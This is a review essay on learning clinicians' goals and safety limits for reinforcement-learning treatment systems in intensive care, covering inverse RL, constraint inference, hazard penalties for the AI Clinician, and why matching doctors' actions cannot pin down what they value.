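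One of the reversals concerns thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots occurred in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't, while adverse events occurred in 5% and 1% respectively. Before that trial, a doctor who avoided the stockings was departing from the guidelines but was right about the harm. Pruning towards guideline care would have removed the records of that doctor's decisions, which were the ones worth learning from.

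A majority can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the patient. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, a paper from the company Altitude, object to treating departures from consensus as clinicians' errors. In their example, software advises 50 primary care doctors to prescribe a heart failure drug that guidelines recommend, and 35 decline because they don't trust their own skill with it. A model that treats each refusal as a preference would rate the drug as a poor choice. The numbers are invented and the paper reports no results, but the situation is plausible. The choices of an inexperienced group of doctors could likewise make referral to a specialist look like the safe option in every case.

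The majority view can also be unreliable when experts are asked for their verdicts. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), 11 intensive care consultants in Glasgow rated how ill patients were in the same 60 cases. Their agreement was 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models built from a majority vote were consistently worse than the best available models at predicting whether patients left intensive care alive or died there.

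But the same study gives the correction view some support. In most cases, the best models came from a consensus among only those consultants whose ratings a model could learn well. So filtering experts can work, at least for severity ratings, when they are selected for their own consistency rather than their agreement with the group.

### Ranking treatment by what happened next

The *Smart Imitator* study by Perera and colleagues avoids the majority as a standard. Its rules, written with clinicians, judge each treatment step by the patient's condition at the next one. The simpler sepsis rule marks a step as "nonoptimal" if the SOFA score rises, lactate rises and is at least 4, and mean blood pressure ends up below 70 or above 80. From these steps, the researchers build three policies:

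- The nonoptimal policy imitates the steps that the rule marked.
- The optimal policy imitates the remaining steps, with extra training to keep it away from the marked ones.
- The suboptimal policy imitates an artificial mixture, which takes each action from the optimal or the nonoptimal policy with equal probability.

The researchers apply all three policies to the same recorded patient states, which gives three versions of each trajectory. They then use the formula for comparisons to fit a reward whose total is highest for the optimal version and lowest for the nonoptimal one. For example, if the higher-ranked of two versions has a total of 2 and the other has a total of 1, the formula gives a 73% probability that the higher-ranked version is better, and training raises that probability. Finally, they use ordinary RL to train a new policy on the reward.

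Ranking has an advantage over plain IRL because it does not require any doctor in the data to be perfect. If the learned reward captures what separates worse treatment from better, it may also identify treatment better than any in the records. Robotics researchers have studied this idea in theory, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes ranked demonstrations as sufficient for outperforming imperfect demonstrators. Some researchers rank surgical demonstrations for the same reason. The approach depends on the ranking being right, and in *Smart Imitator* the middle rank is not based on any clinician's judgement of mediocre care.

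For 12,305 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, Perera and colleagues estimate mortality of 11.9% under their best policy, 14.8% under the best competing method and 21.4% under the clinicians. For 1,601 people with diabetes at a Singapore hospital, they estimate that 58% would end treatment with high long-term blood sugar under their policy, compared with 74% under the clinicians. These estimates come from old records, and neither policy was used to treat patients. It would be extraordinary to cut sepsis deaths almost in half by changing only fluids and vasopressors, so an error in the estimate is a more likely explanation than such poor treatment by the clinicians.

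The simple rule also marks the right treatment as poor when a very sick patient gets worse after it. Perera and colleagues recognise this and offer another rule, which groups similar patients and marks a step as poor only if the patient worsened on more measures than the group's average. This is better, but it can group patients only by what the dataset records. It would also mark some treatments as poor even if every treatment in a group were equally good, because some patients would do worse than average by chance.

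The opposite error occurs when a bad decision turns out well. None of the sepsis rules includes the vasopressor dose or how fast it changed, so a reckless jump in dose would count as good treatment if the patient happened to be stable four hours later.

### Inferring limits instead of a score

Some researchers look for limits that clinicians respect, an approach called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. They argue, as *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) does, that experts often can't state their limits because the limits are part of their expertise. The model keeps the maximum-entropy formula but gives a probability of zero to any trajectory that breaks a limit:

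P(trajectory) = exp(R) / Z if it breaks no limit, and 0 otherwise

R is the total reward of the trajectory, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted trajectories. Suppose the reward alone predicts that doctors will choose a high dose 30% of the time, but they never choose it. Forbidding the high dose makes each of their actual choices 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as likely, so over 100 decisions the evidence for a limit is overwhelming. If the reward had predicted the high dose only 0.1% of the time, forbidding it would barely improve the fit, and the algorithm would have little evidence for a limit.

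*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) extends this to experts with different goals. Its algorithm sorts trajectories into groups, infers a separate reward for each group, and looks for limits that all the groups share. This is attractive because the careful minority of doctors who treat early could form their own group and stay in the data. However, the researcher must choose the number of groups in advance.

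Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm only on small grids of squares, where one simulated traveller preferred grass, another preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. From 20 routes, the algorithm correctly identified the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither traveller had gone there. The equivalent mistake in a hospital would be to call a drug unsafe because the pharmacy didn't stock it.

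Their algorithm considers limits only on squares that nobody visited, so a single visit rules out a limit. This would cause the opposite problem with clinical records. Clinicians in Jia and colleagues' data occasionally made the largest possible vasopressor jump, so the algorithm could never infer a limit on such jumps, however strongly clinicians disapprove of them.

Constraint inference usually requires recorded decisions to meet a higher standard than pruning does. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) defines the problem as recovering constraints from people who maximise the reward while respecting every constraint. Intensive care records don't meet that standard. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) checked MIMIC-III decisions against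 rules based on sepsis guidelines, such as giving enough fluid before high-dose vasopressors, and found that clinicians broke the rules 7.9% of the time. Some of those clinicians may have had good reasons that nobody recorded. But if even a few breaches were mistakes, an algorithm that permits everything clinicians did will permit those mistakes too.

### An inferred limit for sepsis treatment

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* infers constraints from real sepsis records and uses them alongside a hand-written reward. To learn a constraint, the algorithm needs examples of treatment that violates it, but the records don't label any, so the researchers generate them. They train a model on the records of 14,313 patients to predict both treatments and their effects, then set its target reward very high and count the trajectories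 it produces as violations. Another network uses the patient's history and current state to learn a cost that is low for the clinicians' trajectories and high for the generated ones.

This procedure treats a reward well above what doctors achieved as a sign of unsafe treatment. That may be sensible when the reward is crude, because a policy can often lower the SOFA score on paper by doing something reckless. But if doctors were slow to treat, the procedure could also count faster, better treatment as a violation. The paper describes its assumption that the experts were optimal as unrealistic.

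The inferred cost rises with mortality and as SOFA score, lactate and blood pressure become abnormal. The paper presents the link with mortality as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of decisions. However, sicker patients die more often even with perfect care, so a score that measured only severity of illness would show the same pattern.

The inferred limit had a small effect on treatment by the paper's main measure, the survival rate among the patients whose recorded doses were closest to the policy's. That rate was 58.9% without a limit and 60.0% with the inferred one, compared with the 50% that random matching would give. A hand-written limit on maximum doses did worse, at 57.8%, and led the policy to stop giving vasopressors almost entirely.

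The dosing figures can't all be right unless they are on different scales. The paper gives the new policy's maximum vasopressor dose as 0.11 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but puts that policy's typical difference from clinicians' doses at 1.13. A policy of never giving the drug differed by only 0.32.

Neither this study nor the one by Shah and colleagues reports showing an inferred limit to a clinician. The sepsis researchers compared their cost function with normal ranges for vital signs and laboratory results, which can show that a patient is ill but not that a treatment is unacceptable. An intensivist could have told them which doses were too high or too low for particular patients, and would probably have soon pointed out the policy's low maximum dose.

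## The view that safety has to be stated separately

In safety engineering, experts list the ways a model could hurt a patient before anyone relies on it. They turn each into a requirement, which the developers impose during training and check afterwards. Doctors' usual practice can serve as a comparison, but it doesn't set the limits. On this view, a reward function inferred from practice would have to pass the same checks as any other, however well it fitted the records.

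### From hazards to requirements

A safety programme at the University of York developed one method for doing this, called AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work into six stages. Developers decide which safety requirements apply to the model, translate them into terms a model can meet, prepare the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. If a check fails, they go back to an earlier stage. The result is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

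AMLAS was designed for models that learn from labelled examples, where an expert can often call a single output right or wrong. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to RL, where a single action is harder to judge. In the paper's example, a hazard analysis for a delivery vehicle finds that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could damage the goods, so the requirement limits the total time there rather than forbidding any single step. Low blood pressure is similar, since an hour at a MAP of 54 is much less dangerous than ten hours.

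Imrie and colleagues describe two ways to build a requirement into training, both of which medical researchers have tried. A developer can either subtract a penalty from the reward each time the policy violates the requirement, or count violations in a separate cost function and cap the expected total.

### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

The main medical example is the AI Clinician, an RL system from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Its reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if the patient had died, so it was not inferred from clinicians' decisions. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to this system. They also measured how often clinicians' recorded decisions, the kind of data IRL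 would learn from, met the experts' definition of a hazard.

The work began when Yan Jia, who had led the earlier study of sudden vasopressor changes, noticed that no hard rule stopped the AI Clinician from making obviously dangerous decisions. Clinicians on the team then defined treatments that would be "unquestionably dangerous", according to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022). With no expert consensus on sepsis treatment and no good simulator for testing limits, they relied on the literature and their own opinion, and chose scenarios with extreme underdoses and overdoses of the two drugs. Two of these scenarios use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

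| Scenario | Patient's condition | Treatment given | Data points at risk | Clinicians' decisions that met the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose (above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP of 55 or less and CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
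| D | MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid rate (above 240 mL an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The data came from MIMIC-III. Festor and colleagues report that clinicians made one of the four decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, or 2.2%. The counts in the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more. Such a round difference looks more like an addition error than the result of double counting, though a decision can meet two scenarios at once.

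The low overall rate hides a marked disagreement between the records and the experts. They agree on scenario B, since clinicians almost never gave the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure. But in scenario A, when MAP was below 55, clinicians made the "unquestionably dangerous" choice to withhold treatment more than half the time. If scenario A is treated as a single choice between withholding treatment and doing anything else, the exp(Q) formula gives withholding a reward 0.15 higher. In scenario B, it gives the dangerous dose a reward 3.66 lower than the alternatives. A reward inferred from these records could therefore strongly penalise one of the experts' hazards and slightly favour another. This doesn't establish whether the flagged decisions were errors, but the inferred reward clearly wouldn't match the experts' stated judgement on scenario A.

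Part of that mismatch may come from how the researchers defined the scenario. They justify it by the danger of *sustained* untreated low blood pressure, but their definition doesn't include duration, so a brief dip counts the same as the tenth hour without treatment. Imrie and colleagues describe the same problem with judging actions one at a time.

Festor and colleagues also trained models to predict, from a patient's other measurements, when clinicians would make a flagged decision:

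- In scenario A, the patients tended to have low SOFA scores (little organ failure), low lactate, no sedation and little fluid so far. The researchers suggest that clinicians tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.
- In scenario B, they had high SOFA scores and passed a lot of urine. Clinicians may have raised the dose when these patients needed it, then left it high by mistake.
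- In scenario C, they were again less sick, but had low urine output and a low fluid balance, which suggests that they did need fluid.
- In scenario D, they had accumulated a lot of fluid and passed little urine. Doctors commonly give fluid to such patients, although it may not help the kidneys.

### What the penalty changed

The team then retrained the AI Clinician, subtracting 30 points from the reward for every recorded decision that matched a scenario. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the policy. Clinicians defined the hazards, but no clinician judged how bad each one was, and an untreated MAP of 54 received the same penalty as an overdose of fluid.

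The retrained system made a flagged recommendation at 18,929 data points, 12% fewer than the clinicians. More than half of that improvement existed before anyone added a penalty, because the original AI Clinician had made only 20,079. The penalty itself reduced flagged recommendations by about 6%. (If the clinicians' total should really be 22,489, the 12% becomes 16%, but the effect of the penalty stays the same.)

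This is a small effect for treatments that experts consider unquestionably dangerous, and it shows that a penalty is a weak limit. Suppose survival earns 100 points and death loses 100. The system would still choose a flagged treatment if it estimated that the treatment raised the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points, and estimates from patchy hospital records can easily be wrong by that much. The retrained version still had no hard rule against such treatments, which was Jia's original objection.

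Festor and colleagues argue that the extra safety reduced performance only slightly. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians' was about 0, and some fall was inevitable because the new reward subtracts points. They didn't test whether patients did worse after flagged decisions, because that is difficult to do reliably from old records. The evidence against the four treatments is therefore expert opinion and earlier research. That is reasonable for a study of whether a system is consistent with clinicians' judgement, but it doesn't show that the retrained system would save lives.

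### Limits taken from guidelines

Researchers can also take their limits from published guidelines. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* does this for sepsis, with a reward of +1 if the patient survives the hospital stay and −1 if not. Each decision has a cost of 1 if it breaks a rule based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

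ordinary loss + λ × (average cost − 0.10)

where λ sets how heavily violations count. The aim is to keep the average at or below 0.10.

| Source of decisions | Guideline violations | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| Policy using measurements only, no limit | 18.2% | 0.591 |
| Same policy with the limit | 7.8% | 0.582 |
| Policy also using clinical notes and patterns in what staff recorded, no limit | 13.1% | 0.679 |
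| Same policy with the limit | 5.3% | 0.662 |

Without a limit, both policies violated the guidelines much more often than the clinicians did, so rewarding survival was not enough to keep them within the guidelines. Adding the limit more than halved the violations and hardly changed the estimated value. The effect was much larger than that of the AI Clinician's penalty, although the two studies count different things.

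However, the limit allows one decision in ten to break a rule, and the clinicians had already met it. Such a limit suits guidelines with legitimate exceptions, but it would be a strange way to forbid something unquestionably dangerous. The safety judgement also belongs to the people who wrote the guidelines. A program counted the violations, so no clinician considered whether a particular one was justified.

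### Asking which outcome is better

Some judgements are hard to write as a limit. A drug for Parkinson's disease may reduce tremor but cause hallucinations, and there is no standard scale for weighing one against the other. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) propose showing clinicians pairs of outcomes, each described by 13 symptoms and complications, and asking which they prefer. Clinicians also see the patient's age, sex and years with the disease, but not which drug led to which outcome.

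The method uses the answers to estimate Ψ, the probability that clinicians would prefer the outcome under the first drug to the outcome under the second. It averages over the outcomes each drug might produce in similar patients, and recommends the first drug if Ψ is above 0.5.

The method chooses the comparisons most likely to improve the estimate of Ψ, because each one takes up clinicians' time. If neither drug affects sleep, for example, there is little point in asking how clinicians weigh sleep against tremor. When one drug had mixed effects of moderate size, the error after 80 comparisons was 0.0024, versus 0.0106 with random selection. When the drugs produced nearly the same outcomes, the method did no better than existing ways of choosing comparisons.

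Giordani and colleagues used a formula, with weights they chose themselves, to simulate a clinician's answers to these questions instead of asking practising clinicians. They acknowledge that real clinicians will disagree with one another and give inconsistent answers.

Ψ is also a flawed measure of safety because it reflects how often an outcome is preferable and can miss how much worse the alternative is. Suppose a drug slightly reduces tremor in 60% of patients and causes severe hallucinations in the other 40%. If clinicians reliably prefer less tremor and reliably prefer no hallucinations, Ψ is 0.6 and the method recommends the drug. Most clinicians would probably refuse to prescribe it. Clinicians also never see the treatment when they compare outcomes, so they can't judge whether the dose was safe.

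### Bringing in patients and communities

Patients can supply the judgement instead. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) uses questionnaire answers to estimate how each patient weighs a treatment's benefit against its toxicity, and lets that weighting change during treatment. Patients should have a say in how much toxicity to accept, but this is a different judgement from a clinician's view of whether a dose is safe, and a desperate patient may accept a dose that no doctor would give.

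Templin and colleagues want to combine the views of communities and doctors in a method called Participatory-informed Preference Optimization (PiPrO). They cite a survey about cholesterol-lowering drugs in which patients cared most about liver damage, followed by how and how often they had to take the drug. Doctors and other providers put those last two at the bottom of a list of six. PiPrO calculates one score from a community's description of a case and another from a physician's, then mixes them:

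combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

The program learns α from feedback. In the tests, α shifted to favour the physicians when the community's feedback was noisy and to favour the community when the physicians' feedback was biased. It often shifted too far, tending towards 0 or 1 when only one source was poor, although predictions were most accurate with α between about 0.4 and 0.6. So a group could lose nearly all its influence even though its views still improved the predictions.

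Although the plan was participatory, the study had no live participants. A language model, Llama 3.1, produced the text behind both the community's and the physicians' descriptions of 10,000 invented cases. A program generated the feedback, and no practising clinician checked the feedback. The outcome was also whether patients take their medication, so the results provide very little evidence about safety.

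Singh and colleagues would at least use real clinicians' decisions. They would treat each rejection of a software recommendation as a preference for what the clinician did instead. This is better evidence than an ordinary treatment record, because the clinician saw a specific alternative and turned it down. Their proposed design gives more weight to clinicians with higher estimated skill and later adds patient outcomes.

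### Reading judgements out of clinical notes

Doctors already write down some of their judgements, so Tan and colleagues had a language model score discharge summaries from 1 to 5. The doctors who wrote the summaries knew how each patient had fared. Three practising clinicians checked a sample of the scores. Their agreement with the model was 0.910, where 1 is perfect agreement, and their agreement with one another was 0.917. All three also co-wrote the paper, so a check by outsiders would be more convincing.

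The model's score was within one point of the clinicians' 98.9% of the time. But scores of 1 and 2 are for patients who died and 3 to 5 are for survivors, so giving every death a 2 and every survivor a 4 would always come within one point. The 0.910 is better evidence that the model scored the summaries much as a clinician would.

The difference between 1 and 2 is the closest these scores come to a safety judgement. A patient who died suddenly, when something might have been done, gets a 1, and one who died after a long, expected decline gets a 2.

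The reward that Tan and colleagues learned from these scores penalises high doses of fluid and vasopressor in patients with little organ failure and favours moderate doses in the sickest. An intensivist might well agree with both. But patients who looked fairly well in the data and still received high doses may have been sicker than their measurements suggested, so the reward could be penalising high doses for the effects of the illness.

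### Disputed thresholds and missing hazards

Experts who try to state safety limits soon disagree about numbers. Festor and colleagues accept that no clear threshold defines low or high blood pressure, and that CVP is a poor measure of whether a patient needs fluid. They repeated their comparison over a range of blood pressure thresholds, and the original AI Clinician still made fewer flagged decisions than clinicians in every scenario except C, where the difference was not statistically significant. The result therefore doesn't depend on choosing exactly 55 or 95, but it doesn't show which threshold is right.

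A good reply to the objection is that experts don't need to agree on everything. The Glasgow consultants who often disagreed about how ill patients were might still all object to leaving a MAP of 40 untreated. Limits set at the extremes can win wide support, but they leave out harder cases. None of the four scenarios covers a patient with a MAP of 60, for whom some careful doctors would give a vasopressor and others would wait.

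Even extreme limits have exceptions. Doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure very high after some brain haemorrhages to maintain the blood supply to the brain. The AI Clinician's penalty applied to those decisions too. An expert can easily add an exception to a written rule, but a program can apply the exception only if the dataset records the reason for it.

The lists are also incomplete, as Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez would expect. Festor and colleagues name several hazards they left out, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. Sudden vasopressor changes are also missing, so a policy could take a patient with a MAP of 70 from no vasopressor to 0.6 micrograms per kilogram per minute in one step without meeting any of the four scenarios. Using AMLAS wouldn't necessarily reveal such an omission. Imrie and colleagues explain that the method takes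 as given that its initial requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case.

Experts can add hazards as they discover them, and Festor and colleagues designed their process to allow this. Combining the two approaches would also make sense, since clinical practice can reveal goals that experts forget to state, and stated limits can rule out habits that experts reject. But the AI Clinician and the guideline study both add limits to rewards based on survival, so neither shows how well such limits would work with an inferred reward.

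### When the stated goal misleads

A badly chosen goal can push a policy towards dangers that an incomplete list of hazards would only fail to rule out. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, tested this with records of 47,144 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV. They trained two policies to choose hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative, and wrote both rewards by hand. One policy was trained only to reduce pain, and the other to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Both rewards also penalised departures from the doses that clinicians gave.

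The researchers then measured how closely each patient's recorded doses matched each policy. Patients whose treatment was closer to the pain-only policy had less pain but were slightly more likely to die (a correlation of 0.119). Those whose treatment was closer to the joint policy were less likely to die (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. For them, the pain-only policy recommended more opioids and less propofol, a sedative, while the joint policy reduced opioids.

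Any clinician would endorse relieving pain, so this is a good warning about stating one goal and leaving the rest unsaid, but it isn't good evidence that the pain-only doses would kill patients. Doctors often give opioids to people who are already dying, which could produce the same correlation even if the doses were harmless. The joint policy also had a built-in advantage, because its training rewarded it for recommending the kind of treatment that survivors had received. Closeness to the joint policy also had the stronger link with low pain, even though the other policy was trained only to reduce pain. That suggests the correlations partly reflect which patients received which drugs. Romero-Hernández and Camara call the findings preliminary and observational.

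Their remedy was to state a second goal, but this still allows the policy to trade safety for pain relief. The joint reward penalises a death ten times as heavily as a whole stay in the worst possible pain. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the policy should therefore accept up to a 10-percentage-point increase in the risk of death to take a patient from constant maximum pain to none. Some clinicians might accept that for a patient near the end of life, but hardly any would for a patient expected to recover.

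## Whether matching clinicians' actions shows what they value

Researchers usually test an inferred reward by action matching, which measures how often the reward leads to the same actions clinicians took. A high score often isn't strong evidence of what clinicians value, because very different rewards can score as well, even with perfect records of unlimited numbers of patients. In Yu and colleagues' study of ventilation and sedation, for example, equal weights matched almost as many decisions as the inferred weights did.

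### Different rewards behind the same decisions

Some differences between rewards are harmless. If the scale changes or a constant is added to every reward, a clinician who read the changed version would still see the same things ranked as better or worse. The constant does matter if stays vary in length, because a bonus for each hour makes long stays look better. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that choices alone can't separate the scale of a reward from the amount of randomness.

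Potential-based shaping is a more serious problem. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called a potential, and adds the expected change in potential to the reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

The best policy stays the same because the potential added at the end of each step cancels the potential subtracted at the start of the next. Only −Φ for the patient's first state remains, and treatment decisions can't change it.

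Shaping can move a penalty from one state to another. In the earlier example, an invented patient's blood pressure is 55, with a 30% chance of falling to 47 if the doctor waits and a 5% chance if the doctor gives a vasopressor. Reward A in the table is the reward from that example. Reward B is a shaped version of A, with a potential of −10 at 47 and 0 everywhere else, and no discounting.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
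|---|---|---|
| Having a pressure of 47 | −10 | 0 |
| Waiting at 55 | 0 | −3 |
| Giving a vasopressor at 55 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Predicted treatment rate at 55 | 82% | 82% |
| Predicted rate if the risk of waiting falls to 10% | 38% | 82% |

Reward A gives a penalty at 47, whereas Reward B gives none there but penalises waiting at 55. A clinician could easily say which is closer to their own view, but both fit the hospital's records equally well.

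The last row shows why the difference matters. Suppose another hospital has better monitoring, so waiting is less risky there. A system trained on A would treat less often there, while a system trained on B would treat as often as before. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general result that rewards that explain the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. Chang and colleagues' argument that an inferred goal can carry over to a new hospital therefore holds for A but not for B.

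Adversarial IRL, the method used by both Chang and colleagues and Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, is meant to solve this by learning the shaping term separately and discarding it. Rawat and Rust explain that this recovers the true reward (up to a constant) only under two strict conditions: the reward must depend on the state alone, and each action taken from a given state must always lead to the same next state. Clinical data fail the second condition because patients given the same dose respond differently. The first condition would exclude reward B, but it would also exclude reward A, which includes a penalty for giving the drug.

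One reward that always fits doctors' behaviour perfectly is the logarithm of the probability that they choose each action. If they treat 80% of patients at 55, treating gets ln 0.8, or −0.22, and waiting gets ln 0.2, or −1.61. This reward restates how often doctors treat without explaining why. Van der Laan and colleagues show that every other reward that fits the same behaviour is a shaped version of this one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all of these rewards. For any choice of long-run values for the states, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed behaviour.

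### Separating what doctors want from how they err

All of this assumes that the model correctly describes how doctors turn their goals into decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person's policy comes from a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward into actions. The planner includes the person's biases and mistakes.
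2. Watching someone can reveal their policy at most, however long the observer watches.
3. Any reward at all can produce that policy if the planner is strange enough. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. So behaviour alone rules out no reward.
4. Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward.
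5. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they did at each moment.
6. A sensible pair is probably more complicated, because it must specify every bias and how strong it is.
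7. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner minimise reward where it used to maximise, gives the same behaviour with a program of about the same length.

When the doctors leave 20% of patients with a pressure of 55 untreated, the sensible explanation might be that they want to protect patients but sometimes get distracted. The records fit equally well if the doctors want to leave exactly those patients untreated, or if they want to harm patients but usually fail. People reject the last explanation because of what they already know about doctors, not because of the records.

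The early steps are nearly impossible to dispute, but the later ones are less certain. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. They call step 6 a conjecture and support it with examples, such as people whose bias about prices is stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would therefore need a lot of detail. However, the conclusion doesn't depend on step 6, because step 7 already means that simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

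*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that two scientific theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. Rewards that explain the same actions equally well aren't interchangeable once a machine starts to maximise them. Reward A and its exact opposite could both explain what doctors did last year, but a machine maximising the opposite would act to lower blood pressure to 47.

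### Assumptions that narrow the choice

It is very reasonable to assume that doctors, as trained professionals, are competent, and this assumption rules out the reversed reward. Armstrong and Mindermann would accept it as a normative assumption, their term for one that observers have to supply themselves because they can't learn it from the data.

But assuming that doctors are generally competent doesn't establish how often they err or in which direction. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that errors are random and that worse errors are rarer, so if most doctors wait too long to treat, it will infer that waiting is good. Even variation that looks random may not be error. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives inferring physicians' implicit trade-offs between risk and benefit as one use for these methods. It also proves that a model in which people choose partly at random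 makes the same predictions as one in which they always choose the best action but know something that the researcher doesn't.

Watching doctors in several environments can help with shaping. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant, if patients' responses to treatment differ enough between them. In the invented example, the treatment rate of doctors who moved to the hospital with better monitoring would either fall to 38% or stay at 82%, which would show whether they hold reward A or B. In practice, researchers would have to compare different doctors at different hospitals, who may have different values as well as different patients. The doctors would also need to know that the risk had changed. Adding environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since a strange enough planner can explain behaviour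 in all of them.

Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction, in which giving up on a story has a reward of zero. That is plausible for readers, but medicine has no obvious equivalent. If "no treatment" had a reward of zero in every state, leaving a patient untreated would be no worse in itself at a pressure of 40 than at 80. Researchers would be assuming the answer to the question they wanted to ask. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* considers other assumptions, such as a reward that rarely changes over time or one that combines only a few features. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez penalised non-zero values in training, which favoured rewards that are mostly zero, but the records contain no evidence that clinicians are indifferent to most states.

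A more modest approach is to accept that many rewards fit and look for conclusions that hold for all of them. This is called partial identification, and van der Laan and colleagues give an example. With the table's original risks, always treating is better than always waiting by 1.5 under A, under B, and under the logarithm of the doctors' choice probabilities. They prove that all rewards that explain the same behaviour give the same differences between policies. These rewards also give the same prediction of how doctors would choose if a hospital removed one treatment from the menu, so some predictions can be made without knowing the true reward.

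The proof requires patients' responses and the discount factor to stay the same. If the risk of waiting falls to 10%, always treating becomes worse than always waiting by 0.5 under A but remains better by 1.5 under B. The comparison also measures value using the reward inferred from the doctors' own actions, so it will favour undertreatment if the doctors systematically undertreat.

When the candidate rewards disagree, someone must decide which to use. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups. Some pick an arbitrary reward that fits, some guard against the worst reward that fits, and some average over the rewards that fit. They prefer averaging, but show that the obvious average, which counts every reward with values between −1 and 1 equally, is biased because it makes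 some policies more likely than others before any data are seen. They derive a fairer average and a formula for computing it.

Averaging seems a poor way to choose a safety penalty, though. If one reward function that fits clinicians' actions gives an overdose a small penalty and another gives it an extreme one, the average is a moderate penalty that may match no clinician's view. Preparing for the worst is closer to how people usually handle serious harm, although Lazzati and Metelli warn that it can be too cautious and hard to compute.

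### Opposite rewards with the same score

Chang and colleagues provide the clearest clinical evidence that action matching can miss these differences. They used 9,404 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III in which patients had at least two treatments for low blood pressure. They divided the first 72 hours into two-hour steps and sorted doses of fluid and vasopressor into four levels each, giving 16 possible treatments. Their version of adversarial IRL bases the reward on the patient's predicted condition after treatment, because doctors treat with the future in mind.

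Researchers compared two forms of reward based on 29 measurements. The linear form has a single weight for each measurement, so a higher value is either always better or always worse. The additive form has a separate curve for each measurement and adds the results, so a middle range can score highest. The rewards were very different, but the linear model matched 74.8% of clinicians' decisions and the additive model 74.7%, a difference well within the margin of error.

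| Measurement | Additive reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | Rises above 65, falls after 100 | Rises slightly |
| Lactate, which rises in shock | Drops sharply above 2 | Higher is better |
| Level of consciousness | Higher is better | Lower is better |
| Systolic (peak) blood pressure | Higher is better, even near 200 | Lower is better |
| Urine output | Much worse below 50 | Lower is better |
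| Heart rate | Slower is better, even at 20 | Slower is better |

The linear reward is higher for an unconscious patient with high lactate and little urine. No clinician would endorse that, yet the linear reward had the higher score. Chang and colleagues suggest that a straight line can't fit a preference for a middle range, so the model compensates by reversing the signs of the weights on related measurements.

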